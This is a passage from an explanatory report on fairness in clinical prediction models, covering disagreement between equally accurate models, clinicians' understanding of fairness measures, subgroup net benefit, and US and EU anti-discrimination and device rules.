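Some of this disagreement comes from faults that a developer could detect. The random forest and the support vector machine were poorly calibrated. The neural network seemed well calibrated overall, but about 5% of the patients it didn't flag had a clot, so its estimates below 2% must have been too low on average. Models with similar AUROCs can therefore differ in calibration, and developers should check calibration near the threshold before treating the choice between them as arbitrary.

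Models trained with the same method can also disagree. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their 50. Yet the 50 models did not all give the same diagnosis on some images, and the share of such images ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

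The 50% figure calls for some caution because the ultrasound models had only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, models could count as indistinguishable even if their accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points. A stricter test, which compares models on the same images, found more differences. For one network design on abdominal scans, it could not separate the best model from 12% of the others.

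Counting every image on which any model dissents also overstates the disagreement most patients would experience. If one model in 50 dissents, two models chosen at random will disagree about that image only 4% of the time. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that, in criminal justice, how far the models' predictions overlap matters more than how many good models exist, and that disagreement may be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests. A hospital should therefore report both how often two comparable models disagree and how many patients are affected by any disagreement.

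Lockfisch and colleagues also tested a remedy in which two, five or ten models give a diagnosis only if they all agree, and otherwise leave the case to a doctor. This generally made the diagnoses more accurate and more stable, though not always for breast ultrasound. The method can't catch cases that every model gets wrong, and it gives doctors more cases to review. If the models disagree more often about patients from small groups, those patients will be referred to a doctor more often, so a hospital using this method should record referral rates by group.

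## What clinicians can understand and use

A fairness figure helps in a clinic only if the staff can interpret it. Gadhoumi and colleagues listed interpretability among the likely reasons researchers prefer group measures, but the word covers several abilities. A doctor may be able to explain what a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 70% in group B means without knowing whether the gap is serious. Even a doctor who is sure it is serious may not know what to do differently for a patient from group B.

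### Do people understand the definitions?

The most direct test of comprehension, *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020), used two online surveys to ask members of the public about fairness rules for decisions such as hiring. In the first, 147 people read an everyday description of demographic parity and answered an average of 6.2 of nine questions correctly. The second randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules: demographic parity, equal false-negative rates (the same as equal opportunity), equal false-positive rates or equalised odds.

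The average score in the second survey was 53%. Seven of the nine original questions had only two possible answers, so this score may be little better than guessing. After allowing for education, people given the false-negative rule scored 11 percentage points lower than those given demographic parity. Scores for equalised odds and false-positive rates were also lower, but not significantly. People's confidence in applying the rule was unrelated to their scores, so asking clinicians whether they understand a measure would be a poor way to find out.

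The ranking of the rules may not carry over to medicine. The false-negative rule concerns qualified applicants who don't get a job, which is an odd way to think about hiring, but doctors think about missed cases all the time. The researchers also dropped questions that worked badly, leaving four for the false-negative rule and eight for equalised odds, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Group measures clearly need explaining, but the surveys included no individual measure, so they can't show which kind is easier to understand.

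The closest thing to a comparison among clinicians is a set of interviews from spring 2024. Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues, in *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*, asked six psychiatrists and two clinical psychologists about two models that read clinical notes. One predicted violence by psychiatric inpatients and the other recognised depression. The clinicians rated three group measures and one individual measure, counterfactual token fairness, which checks whether a prediction stays the same after swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she". The table shows how many thought a model should or must satisfy each measure before clinical use:

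| Measure | Violence model | Depression model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false-positive rates | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Equal sensitivity | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Equal accuracy (F1 score) | 3 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Same prediction after swapping gendered words | 0 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

When the clinicians chose between pairs of models, the individual measure ranked last for both tasks. The researchers also noticed that clinicians understood equal opportunity more easily when it was called equal sensitivity, and that the word-swapping measure needed extra explanation. This gives the usual claim some support, because clinicians already know the vocabulary of group measures.

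This is slight support, however, because the study involved eight people and recorded which measures they considered important without testing their understanding. The individual measure was also the shortcut of changing one attribute and keeping everything else the same, so its low ranking is little evidence about measures that compare a patient with similar patients. No study appears to have tested whether clinicians understand group measures better than individual ones.

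Other research has examined clinicians' concerns about bias and their agreement with models, neither of which requires them to interpret a fairness measure. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62% were concerned that AI would replicate human biases. *Cautious optimism* reports interviews with 15 clinicians about the fairness and accuracy of AI in health care. According to the review *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), some clinicians have taken part in fairness evaluations by making decisions with and without a model, or by comparing its output with their own judgement.

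People outside AI research may like individual measures more than specialists do. *I think this is fair* (2025) found that counterfactual fairness and consistency were popular with participants, as was conditional statistical parity, while AI experts often choose group measures such as demographic parity because these are easier to implement. People can prefer a measure without understanding it, but the result weakens the argument that individual measures are too obscure for non-specialists.

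Specialists have trouble with the vocabulary too. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) defines equalised odds as having the same AUROC in each group, although two groups can have the same AUROC and different error rates at the threshold. It also lists equal false-positive rates and equal true-negative rates as separate measures, even though each implies the other. A hospital should therefore report "sensitivity in each group" and avoid names such as "equal opportunity".

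### How Matos and colleagues rate the measures

Matos and colleagues went beyond cataloguing fairness measures and rated them for clinical use. Their ratings do not favour the best-known group measures:

| Measure | Rating | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended if | The legitimate factor does not interact with the protected attribute |
| AUROC parity | Recommended if | A calibration measure accompanies it |
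| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if | There is a clear rationale based on clinical utility |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | The share flagged matters, risk does not differ between groups and the threshold is appropriate |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | The false-positive comparison accompanies it |
| Predictive parity | Use with caution | The negative predictive value comparison accompanies it |
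| Equal calibration | Use with caution | A calibration plot for each group and a discrimination measure accompany it |
| Worst-group sensitivity | Use with caution | The aim is to help the worst-off group, and no outliers are likely |
| Equalised odds | Inadvisable | It merges two error rates, which blurs its meaning |
| Accuracy gap | Inadvisable | It treats all errors alike |
| Two individual measures for survival data | Inadvisable | Nobody has properly validated them in health care |

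Equalised odds is widely used but gets the lowest rating because it is hard to interpret, even though interpretability is supposedly a strength of group measures. The accuracy gap gets the same rating, although some version of accuracy was the most common choice in the studies that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed. The individual measures are rated no higher because they lack validation, not because clinicians found them confusing.

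These ratings are the reviewers' qualitative judgement, which they say should be tested with simulations and real-world data. The ratings are also not entirely consistent, because the reviewers recommend subgroup net benefit while acknowledging that it needs more empirical evaluation, but advise against several other measures for lack of such evaluation. The ratings are best read as informed advice about which measures a hospital should try first.

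### Conditional statistical parity and AUROC parity

Conditional statistical parity, also called conditional demographic parity, compares the shares flagged only among patients who are alike on some legitimate factor. In the hospital example, the model flags 17% of group A and 26% of group B. Suppose it flags half of all patients with diabetes and a tenth of those without, whichever group they belong to. If 17.5% of group A and 40% of group B have diabetes, the difference in diabetes rates accounts for the whole nine-point gap, and the model satisfies conditional statistical parity.

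A clinician can follow this reasoning and challenge it, for example by pointing out that doctors may diagnose diabetes less often in group B, or that the factor itself may result from poor access to care. The condition about interaction matters because diabetes might raise risk much more in one group than in the other, and flagging equal shares of diabetic patients would then be wrong. Matos and colleagues, who also link the measure to European anti-discrimination law, suggest using it to investigate why the shares flagged differ between groups. If known risk factors can't explain the difference, the cause may be a risk factor that nobody has considered or a biased selection of patients.

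AUROC parity requires the model to be equally good in each group at ranking patients who have the outcome above those who don't. The comparison doesn't depend on a threshold. As an example, Matos and colleagues cite Byrd and colleagues, who evaluated a commercial index that predicts deterioration in hospital and divided each group's AUROC by that of a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups but 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity.

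The AUROC uses only the order of the estimates. If a developer doubled every estimated risk in group B, so that 5% became 10%, the group's AUROC would stay the same, but doctors would start treatment at half the intended risk. The AUROC therefore needs a calibration check beside it. Even then, it measures how well the estimates show which of two patients is more likely to fall ill, while doctors normally decide whether to treat one patient.

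### Net benefit in the two groups

Net benefit is closer to the actual decision because it weighs the cases a model finds against the false alarms it raises:

net benefit = [TP − FP × t / (1 − t)] / N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, t/(1 − t) is 1/4, so four false positives cancel out one true positive. In the example:

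- Group A: (720 − 810/4) / 9,000 = 0.0575
- Group B: (140 − 120/4) / 1,000 = 0.11

Group B has a lower sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate than group A, but its net benefit is almost twice as high because the outcome is twice as common there, which gives the model more cases to find. A perfect model would have a net benefit equal to the prevalence, which is 0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

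The model does not favour group B. With group A's error rates, it would produce 160 true positives and 80 false positives per 1,000 patients in group B, for a net benefit of 0.14. Its actual net benefit in group B is 0.03 lower. That difference is equivalent to missing 30 more cases per 1,000 patients, because the model misses 20 more cases and its 40 extra false positives count as much as 10 missed cases.

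Comparing net benefit between groups has a further problem, which Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. A policy of treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 in every group, although it does more harm where the disease is more common. The usual formula leaves out a term for prevalence because it makes no difference when comparing two models on the same patients. It does make a difference when comparing groups, so they put it back:

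subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

The value is 1 if nobody has the outcome and nobody gets unnecessary treatment, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment. λ describes how well treatment works, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully effective. With λ at 1, the example gives:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating nobody | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| The hospital's model | 0.958 | 0.910 | 0.048 |
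| Group A's error rates in both groups | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.018 |

Group A now does better than group B. The model more than halves the gap compared with treating nobody, but it still does less for group B than it would with group A's error rates. A hospital that reported only the narrower gap would hide that shortfall. The figures also can't show why the disease is more common in group B. The cause could be biological or years of poor access to preventive care, and people will judge the remaining gap differently in each case. If the records miss cases in group B, every figure for that group is wrong.

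### The UK Biobank diabetes study

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their models predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people with a risk of 15% or more to a lifestyle programme. They set λ at 0.58, because an earlier trial had found that such a programme reduced the risk of diabetes by 58%. The table shows subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people, for a policy of referring nobody and for a logistic regression model that included ethnicity:

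| Ethnicity | Referring nobody | Using the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

One unit is equivalent to one person staying free of diabetes. The gain of 55 for Asian people therefore amounts to preventing 55 cases per 10,000, after subtracting the harm of unnecessary referrals. The gap between the White and Asian groups fell by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373.

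Leaving ethnicity out of the model made it underestimate risk in the Asian group and miss more cases. This lowered the group's net benefit by 32, which would remove more than half of its gain. Calibration had already revealed the fault, but subgroup net benefit measured its consequences. The researchers also tested referring a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between the groups by 25, but only by harming both with false positives. A hospital that looked only at the gap could mistake this levelling down for progress.

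The same study considered lung cancer screening when there are too few scans for everyone above the threshold. If the health service could scan only 3% of people, it could choose different thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the best combinations, the result varied by 0.8 per 10,000 overall and by 4.2 per 10,000 for the most deprived fifth. A manager can use figures like these to see that favouring the most deprived group would worsen the overall result very little.

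These benefits are calculated, since nobody was referred or scanned because of the models. The main diabetes results also assume that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group, although only about 2% of participants were Asian and 2% Black. The scale is also hard to read. In their summary of the study, Matos and colleagues put "n=" before the values 9,435 and 9,597, as if they were patient counts. A hospital should tell clinicians "55 fewer cases per 10,000 people" and keep the full score for the technical report.

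### Deciding whether a gap matters

No fairness measure comes with a cut-off for how large a gap should cause concern. Liu and colleagues (2023) say that objective thresholds are "desperately needed" to separate reasonable differences from bias, and warn that in a large enough sample even a clinically trivial gap becomes statistically significant. The same gap can also have different consequences at different levels of performance. Matos and colleagues point out that a gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60.

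Hoche and colleagues developed their advice while working on a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. They suggest considering the size of the gap, how many patients it affects and how dangerous the errors are, rather than setting fixed cut-offs. This is sensible, but counting the patients affected can lower the standard for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues raised this objection to weighting gaps by group size. Hoche and colleagues partly answer it by saying that developers should document any gap they don't correct and restrict the model's use accordingly.

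This judgement requires clinicians' knowledge. Those interviewed about the violence model cared most about false positives, which could lead to medication or restrictions on a patient's social life. The original model's false-positive rate for women was 45% of the rate for men. Giving more weight in training to under-represented combinations of sex and outcome raised this ratio to 61% without lowering overall performance. Adjusting uncertain predictions after training raised it to 65% but reduced the F1 score from 0.61 to 0.59. Sogancioglu and colleagues rejected the second method, although it brought the two rates closer together, because the clinicians opposed trading performance for equality.

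Presentation can also change how people judge a gap between groups. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people, most of whom had some knowledge of machine learning, about an imaginary cancer model. In one case, participants learned that separate models for two racial groups were 95% and 85% accurate. They then rated the fairness of three combined models: one with 95% accuracy in both groups, one with 90% in both, and one that kept the original 95% and 85%.

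On average, participants rated the unequal model as the fairest. They clearly preferred it to the model with 90% accuracy in both groups, which fits the case against levelling down. But they also tended to rate it above the model with 95% in both, which would have raised accuracy for one group without lowering it for the other. When they had no figures for the separate models, they preferred the combined model with the higher, equal accuracy. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original figures as a reference point. Clinicians might reason differently, but a hospital could make a gap look acceptable by presenting it beside last year's equally large gap.

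### Using the results for one patient

Suppose a patient from group B has an estimated risk of 18%, just under the 20% threshold. A doctor who knows that the model misses 30% of cases in group B still can't tell whether this patient is one of them, because nobody yet knows if the patient has the outcome.

Some group figures are more useful at this point because they show how often patients with the same prediction have the outcome. Of the 740 unflagged patients in group B, 60 have the outcome, or 8%. In group A the figure is 180 of 7,470, or 2%. Not being flagged is therefore much less reassuring in group B, and a doctor might reasonably order another test. For a patient just below the threshold, calibration at predicted risks near 18% would be more useful still, since the 8% is an average over all unflagged patients, including those at the lowest risk.

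Clinicians need to know the direction of a model's error as much as its size. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes Dutch research in which SCORE2, a European model of cardiovascular risk, performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and those of non-Dutch origin. The advice was to supplement the model with clinical judgement, but a doctor who knows only that a model performs worse can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down. Clinicians get a clearer warning from the finding that a diabetes score from the Framingham study in America overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people.

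A gap between groups also gives little indication of its cause. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* concluded that fairness measures were useful for routine checks but had limited interpretability and could not guide interventions on their own. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Malaysian women in Singapore had worse breast cancer outcomes than women from other ethnic groups. Further investigation traced this to delayed diagnosis, because the women were, for cultural reasons, more hesitant to seek examinations and treatment. Making a model equally accurate for them would not have addressed that hesitancy.

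Chakradeo and colleagues worked with three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes on questions that doctors can ask without calculating anything, such as who developed a model and for which population. Applying the questions to Danish fetal growth charts exposed a possible problem with using Scandinavian babies as the standard. Healthy babies of Southeast Asian descent may be naturally smaller, so the charts could label them too small and lead to unnecessary monitoring. A doctor who knows this can take the parents' background into account at the next scan.

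Individual fairness has an advantage here because doctors often reason from similar patients, and a per-patient score can draw attention to a case that deserves a second look. In the earlier example, a woman had a predicted risk of 18% while her five nearest neighbours averaged 11%. Her doctor could open the five records and look for the difference. The higher estimate may be right if she has a strong family history that the similarity measure leaves out, but the doctor has good reason to question it if the only difference is her postcode.

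This works only if the doctor understands why the model treats those five patients as similar. A cardiologist can dispute an explanation such as "same age band, same symptoms and similar blood results", but not a distance calculated from hundreds of weighted features, even if it predicts experts' judgements well. For bedside use, a simple rule that clinicians can check may be more useful, even if it is slightly less accurate.

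## What the law and reporting guidelines ask for

Some regulators and reporting guidelines call for results on how a model performs in different groups, but none of the instruments below requires a particular fairness measure, and anti-discrimination law is mostly worded to protect individuals. Gadhoumi and colleagues were therefore only partly right to suggest that group measures fit better with regulation.

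| Instrument | Applies to | Results by group | Protection for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 92.210 (United States) | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Not required | Bans discrimination |
| Health IT transparency rule of 2024 (United States) | Developers of certified health-record software | Fairness information disclosed, choice of measure left open | None |
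| FDA draft guidance of 2025 (United States) | Makers of AI medical devices | Recommended | None |
| AI Act (European Union) | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Required in technical documents | Right to an explanation of some decisions |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Service providers, including the NHS | Not required | Bans discrimination |
| TRIPOD+AI (international) | Researchers publishing prediction models | Requested, with confidence intervals | None |

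### The American rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health-care law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added section 92.210 to its regulations under this law. The text is in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, and has three requirements:

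- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate on any of these grounds through their use of patient care decision support tools.
- They have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use.

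The ban took effect in July 2024, and organisations had until May 1, 2025 to comply with the other two requirements. The rule defines a tool as anything, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, so paper risk charts and neural networks both count. In its 2024 explanation of the rule, HHS confirmed that AI is covered, including software that insurers use to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary.

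Section 92.210 names no fairness measure, sets no limit on gaps between groups and doesn't require results by group. A hospital could do much of the identifying by reading each model's list of inputs, without calculating anything. To reduce the risk of discrimination, it would need some idea of which patients a model harms. It could get this by comparing sensitivity, calibration or net benefit between groups, or by comparing the model's predictions for similar patients.

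The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which are a poor guide to bias. A model that used only past health-care costs would have none of the listed inputs, so the hospital would have no specific duty to identify it or reduce its risks, even though costs can understate the needs of Black patients. Only the general ban would apply. But many clinical models use age or sex, so the duty covers them. The hospital must then address the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, and the text does not limit this to the attribute that the tool measures. A hospital that identifies a model because it uses age may therefore also have to consider race.

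La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination*, raise several problems with complying with the rule, including bias through substitute inputs. They recommend standardised guidance and audits of high-risk tools, and consider compliance particularly difficult where outcomes already differ between groups. Closing one gap may then widen another, by the incompatibility theorems, and section 92.210 does not specify how a hospital should choose between them.

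A hospital can't leave the matter to the company that sold it the model. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, the hospital's liability is separate from the developer's, and HHS declined requests to make the two share liability. But a small hospital often has too few patients to check a model itself. In the earlier example, an audit of 1,000 patients had only about a 15% chance of detecting a ten-point gap in sensitivity.

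In a January 2025 letter, HHS gave some advice on using AI under section 1557. *How can providers minimize discrimination in AI?* (ADA News) summarises the letter. A year later, HHS (2026) disavowed or rescinded a number of its civil-rights documents, so a hospital should check the letter's status before relying on it.

Most of the 2024 regulations still stand. In 2025, a federal court struck down provisions that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity, as IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) explains. HHS published a notice about the ruling in June 2026. The ruling otherwise leaves section 92.210 in place.

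### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it to.

In a typical disparate-impact case, the person complaining first shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The organisation can then justify the practice, for example on medical grounds. The organisation may still lose if another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm to the group. This last step matters for prediction models because developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but treat patients differently.

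The cost-based model is a good example of disparate impact. Predicting costs is neutral on its face, but it disadvantaged Black patients, and a more direct measure of health was available. Group measures suit disparate impact claims because these claims compare groups. They don't settle a claim, though, because the organisation may be able to justify the gap.

Disparate treatment is closer to counterfactual fairness. Both concern whether the result would have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. However, the legal test usually depends on the organisation's reasons. A model could fail counterfactual fairness because race affects an input such as income, even if nobody used race or meant to harm anyone.

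The law protects individuals, but it doesn't require individual fairness, whose similarity condition goes further than either legal idea. If a model predicts very different risks for two White men of the same age with almost identical records, it violates the condition, but neither man has a claim of racial discrimination. Courts do consider some comparisons between similar people. For example, evidence that a hospital gave better treatment to a similar patient of another race can help to prove disparate treatment.

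### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In April 2025, a presidential order made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations on December 10, 2025, and HHS announced on July 23, 2026 that it had done the same, with immediate effect.

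LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, lists the provisions HHS removed. The most important one for prediction models banned criteria or methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin. HHS also removed a duty for organisations to take affirmative action to overcome their own past discrimination, and a provision that let them give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

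The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only the government could enforce the disparate-impact provisions. LeadingAge points out that their removal effectively leaves people with such claims no remedy under Title VI.

The Department of Justice bases the change partly on *Sandoval*, in which the Supreme Court stated that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The department argues that regulations meant to carry out a statute can't ban conduct the statute permits. It also argues that the threat of liability pushes organisations to balance their results by race, which may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that the racial categories used to measure gaps are often arbitrary. The director of the HHS civil rights office similarly promised not to pressure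 doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

Rosenbaum (2026), a professor of health law, disagrees. In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, she argues that the statute bans "discrimination" without limiting it to intentional acts. The first regulations, issued soon after Congress passed the Act, already covered disparate impact. She also credits the old test with influencing decisions such as where to locate services and when to provide interpreters. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, warns in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to identify and remedy.

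The Department of Justice has the stronger legal case on what the statute means, because the Supreme Court has adopted its reading. It was less clear whether agencies could go further in their regulations. In *Sandoval*, the Court assumed without deciding that they could, but said those regulations were in "considerable tension" with its earlier rulings.

The critics' practical objection is strong for prediction models. A developer who chooses health-care costs as a target because the data are convenient can harm Black patients without intending to, and a rule limited to intentional discrimination would probably not cover this. The Department of Justice accepts that its change may leave some problems unaddressed. It also describes its enforcement of the disparate-impact provisions since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic", so organisations may have lost a legal incentive that was already fairly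 weak.

### Whether statistical gaps still count as evidence

HHS and the Department of Justice will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination, and HHS says it will look at them "along with other evidence". The Department of Justice also kept a provision that organisations should have racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programmes. Measuring a model's performance by race therefore remains useful, although a gap alone no longer creates liability under these regulations.

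The ten-point gap in sensitivity in the hospital example would be weak evidence of intent, because it could easily arise if the developer had data on fewer patients from group B, or if the available tests predict their illness less well. It would be much stronger evidence alongside an email in which a manager said they preferred the model because it would enrol fewer patients from group B.

The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intentional discrimination requires a decision-maker to have acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. A hospital that measures a gap between groups and keeps using the model therefore hasn't necessarily discriminated intentionally. This should reassure hospitals that fear an audit will create evidence against them, but it also means that an intent test can leave much harm unaddressed.

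### What remains for race, sex, age and disability

Section 1557 takes its specific prohibitions from the regulations under four older laws. The July 2026 rule changed only one set of these, so the position now depends on the protected attribute:

| Attribute | Source of the specific prohibitions | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, national origin | Title VI | HHS removed it in July 2026 |
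| Sex | Title IX, written mainly for education | Explicit only for some matters, such as admission tests |
| Age | Age Discrimination Act | Still covered, with exceptions |
| Disability | Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act | Still covered |

Hospitals must still identify tools that use race as an input and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, because the July rule did not amend section 92.210. What counts as discrimination has probably narrowed, because section 1557 refers back to Title VI, which HHS now enforces only against intentional discrimination. HHS is unlikely to enforce a broader reading that conflicts with its new policy, although a lawyer could argue for one because the section 1557 regulations also contain a general ban that their specific prohibitions expressly do not limit.

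HHS still uses section 1557 in cases about race. In September 2026, it found that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and section 1557 in its admissions (HHS, 2026).

For age and disability, the regulations still cover some practices because of their effects. Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of section 1557, but the Supreme Court has not settled whether people can bring disparate-impact claims under that section or section 504. CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, describes *CVS v. Doe*, in which people with HIV challenged an insurance plan that made them use mail-order pharmacies. They argued that this took away their contact with a pharmacist and threatened their privacy. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on the question.

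Federal enforcement may also be limited. The presidential order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. The order covers more than race, so a hospital's legal duties on age and disability may be wider than what agencies enforce.

An exception in the age regulations allows an organisation to use age as a stand-in for another characteristic if it needs to measure that characteristic, age is a reasonable guide to it, and measuring it directly in each person is impractical. A cardiovascular model that uses age to reflect gradual damage to the arteries might qualify. A model that gave older patients lower priority simply because of their age would be much harder to defend.

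Two changes to the disability rules in 2026 concern other matters. A proposed court settlement would remove only the provisions on community integration, according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026). HHS has also issued a final rule that weakens protection for people with gender dysphoria, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026).

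State law may offer more protection than any of these federal rules. The section 1557 regulations (eCFR) expressly leave such laws in place.

### Can a hospital set different thresholds for different races?

Using race to measure a gap between groups carries much less legal risk than using it to decide who gets treatment. In the earlier example, two patients both had a risk of 18%, but the hospital flagged only the one from group B because each group had its own threshold. If the groups are races, the hospital has openly treated the patients differently because of race.

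The Department of Justice argues that disparate-impact liability encourages organisations to eliminate gaps by treating racial groups differently, which it calls "the exact conduct the Equal Protection Clause forbids". The argument is not specific to clinical models, but setting separate thresholds to equalise sensitivity between races closely fits the conduct it describes.

A hospital that defended separate thresholds for racial groups would probably face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which also governs racial classifications under Title VI. It would have to show that using race served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. It would have a better case if its records understated risk in one group than if the estimates were already well calibrated. Even with biased records, it would struggle to defend the thresholds if it could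 correct the records or improve the model without using race.

A race-specific risk formula raises a similar problem, since the patient's race changes the result. The developer might be able to replace race with the clinical or genetic factors it stands in for, as Liu and colleagues recommend for the kidney donor index. Choosing a better target than health-care costs, or lowering a single threshold for everyone, could also help the worse-served group without assigning treatment by race. A hospital can make these changes in response to a problem found in an audit by race.

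Minimax training is harder to classify because it needs race only while the model is being built. It uses race less directly than a separate threshold for each racial group does, but the developer has still used race to shape the model, so courts might not accept it.

Separate thresholds by sex or age can be easier to justify when they reflect a medical difference. Courts examine government distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race, and the age regulations have their own exceptions. A hospital would still need evidence that separate thresholds improve care, and wanting to make two percentages match would not be enough.

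### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted for employment in 1978, is the closest thing to a numerical fairness test in American discrimination law. Agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness software often applies the same cut-off to other decisions.

The rule compares selection rates, so, like demographic parity, it is usually the wrong test when a disease is more common in one group. The result can also depend on whether one counts favourable or unfavourable results, as the hospital example shows:

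| Figure | Group A | Group B | Lower figure divided by higher | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 17% | 26% | 65% | No |
| Patients not flagged | 83% | 74% | 89% | Yes |
| Cases found | 80% | 70% | 88% | Yes |
| Cases missed | 20% | 30% | 67% | No |

The last two rows describe the same patients, yet a developer could claim that the model passes by reporting the share of cases found, and a critic could claim that it fails by reporting the share missed. In employment, being selected is clearly the favourable result, but in medicine a flag may bring useful treatment, an unnecessary operation or both. Someone therefore has to decide which figure matters before applying the rule.

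A model can also fail the 80% test by chance. If its true sensitivity is 80% in each of two groups, and each group has 20 cases, the measured sensitivities will fail the test about one time in six. A hospital would do better to report both sensitivities and a confidence interval for the difference between them.

### American rules for devices and health records

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products that count as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that developers test a product on patients who represent its intended users and report performance, with uncertainty, for subgroups such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance doesn't specify which group fairness measure to use, such as equal sensitivity or equal calibration. FDA guidance is not binding, whether draft or final, but a company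 that ignores it may have a harder time getting its product approved.

Many clinical prediction models never go through FDA review. In 2016 Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device some software that lets a doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and widened the range of software that it doesn't intend to regulate as a device. A hospital that uses an unreviewed model can't rely on the FDA to have checked how well the model performs in different patient groups.

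The federal health IT rule of 2024 instead requires disclosure from developers of certified health-record software who supply predictive tools that have learned from data. They must give users facts about each tool, including whether it uses race or sex as an input, how the developer tried to make its output fair, and how valid and fair it was in testing. Developers may choose the fairness measure. HHS explained in 2024 that this rule applies to developers while section 92.210 applies to the organisations that use the tools, so a hospital that builds and certifies its own software could have duties under both.

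The two rules work well together, because a hospital can't sensibly reduce a model's risks without knowing how the developer tested it. But in December 2025 the government proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation of health IT. Developers may then stop supplying the information, so hospitals could require subgroup results in their purchasing contracts.

### The European Union's AI Act

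The AI Act comes closer than American law to requiring group comparisons. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess it before sale. Much of the software that helps doctors diagnose disease or choose treatments falls into this category.

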